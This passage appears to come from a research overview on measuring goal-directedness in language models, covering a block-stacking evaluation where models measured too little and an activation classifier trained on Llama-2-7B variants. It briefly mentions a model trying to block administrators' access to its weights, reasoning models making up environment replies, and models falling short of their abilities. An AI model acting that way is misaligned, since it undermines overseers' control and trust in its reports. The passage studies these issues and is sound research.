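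The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the information-gathering and combined tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The most common failing was measuring too little. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four readings by about half that. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking any.

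A low score could have other causes, though the researchers found that difficulty with long texts didn't explain the drop. Combining several steps might be a separate ability, although the logs showed that the models nearly always had the right approach. A model may also have tendencies that compete with the goal in the prompt, such as keeping its answers short after training that rewarded brevity. The low score would then be a sign of another goal, which the measure can't identify. Encouragement in the prompt raised performance somewhat, but not to the level the models' abilities would allow.

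The scores predict behaviour in other tasks to some extent. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly kept that order in a further test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. But all these tasks involve stacking blocks. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies, so the scores may not hold for later models, many of which reason this way.

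### Looking for goals in a model's activations

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for signs of goal-directedness in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different losses, the errors that training tries to reduce. Some versions had a loss on only one token of each text, others on ten tokens, and others had a dense loss, which gives feedback throughout the text. A loss on one token resembles the reward in the corridor, which comes only at the end. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to recognize the kind of loss from the activations.

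The classifier separated the versions and placed those trained on ten tokens between the other two kinds. It also classified training on one randomly chosen token as sparser than training on ten, though its training data contained no examples of this. It worked across different datasets too, with some noise. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence that classifiers for goal-directedness can generalize.

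But the classifier detects how a model was trained, which is only assumed to indicate goal-directedness. A model that learned from one token in each text may have learned only to produce that token. Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers using such methods collect examples of systems that supposedly have goals and hope the classifier will generalize from them. Their objection about how finely to specify a goal applies to activations as well as behaviour. One of their examples is a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. Its developers would want to know about that particular goal, and a general score for goal-directedness would not reveal it.

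A classifier may also detect information that a model contains but never uses. Researchers can get stronger evidence that a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as it did with Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader. To predict behaviour from the representation, they would also have to show that it has the same effect in situations unlike those already tested.
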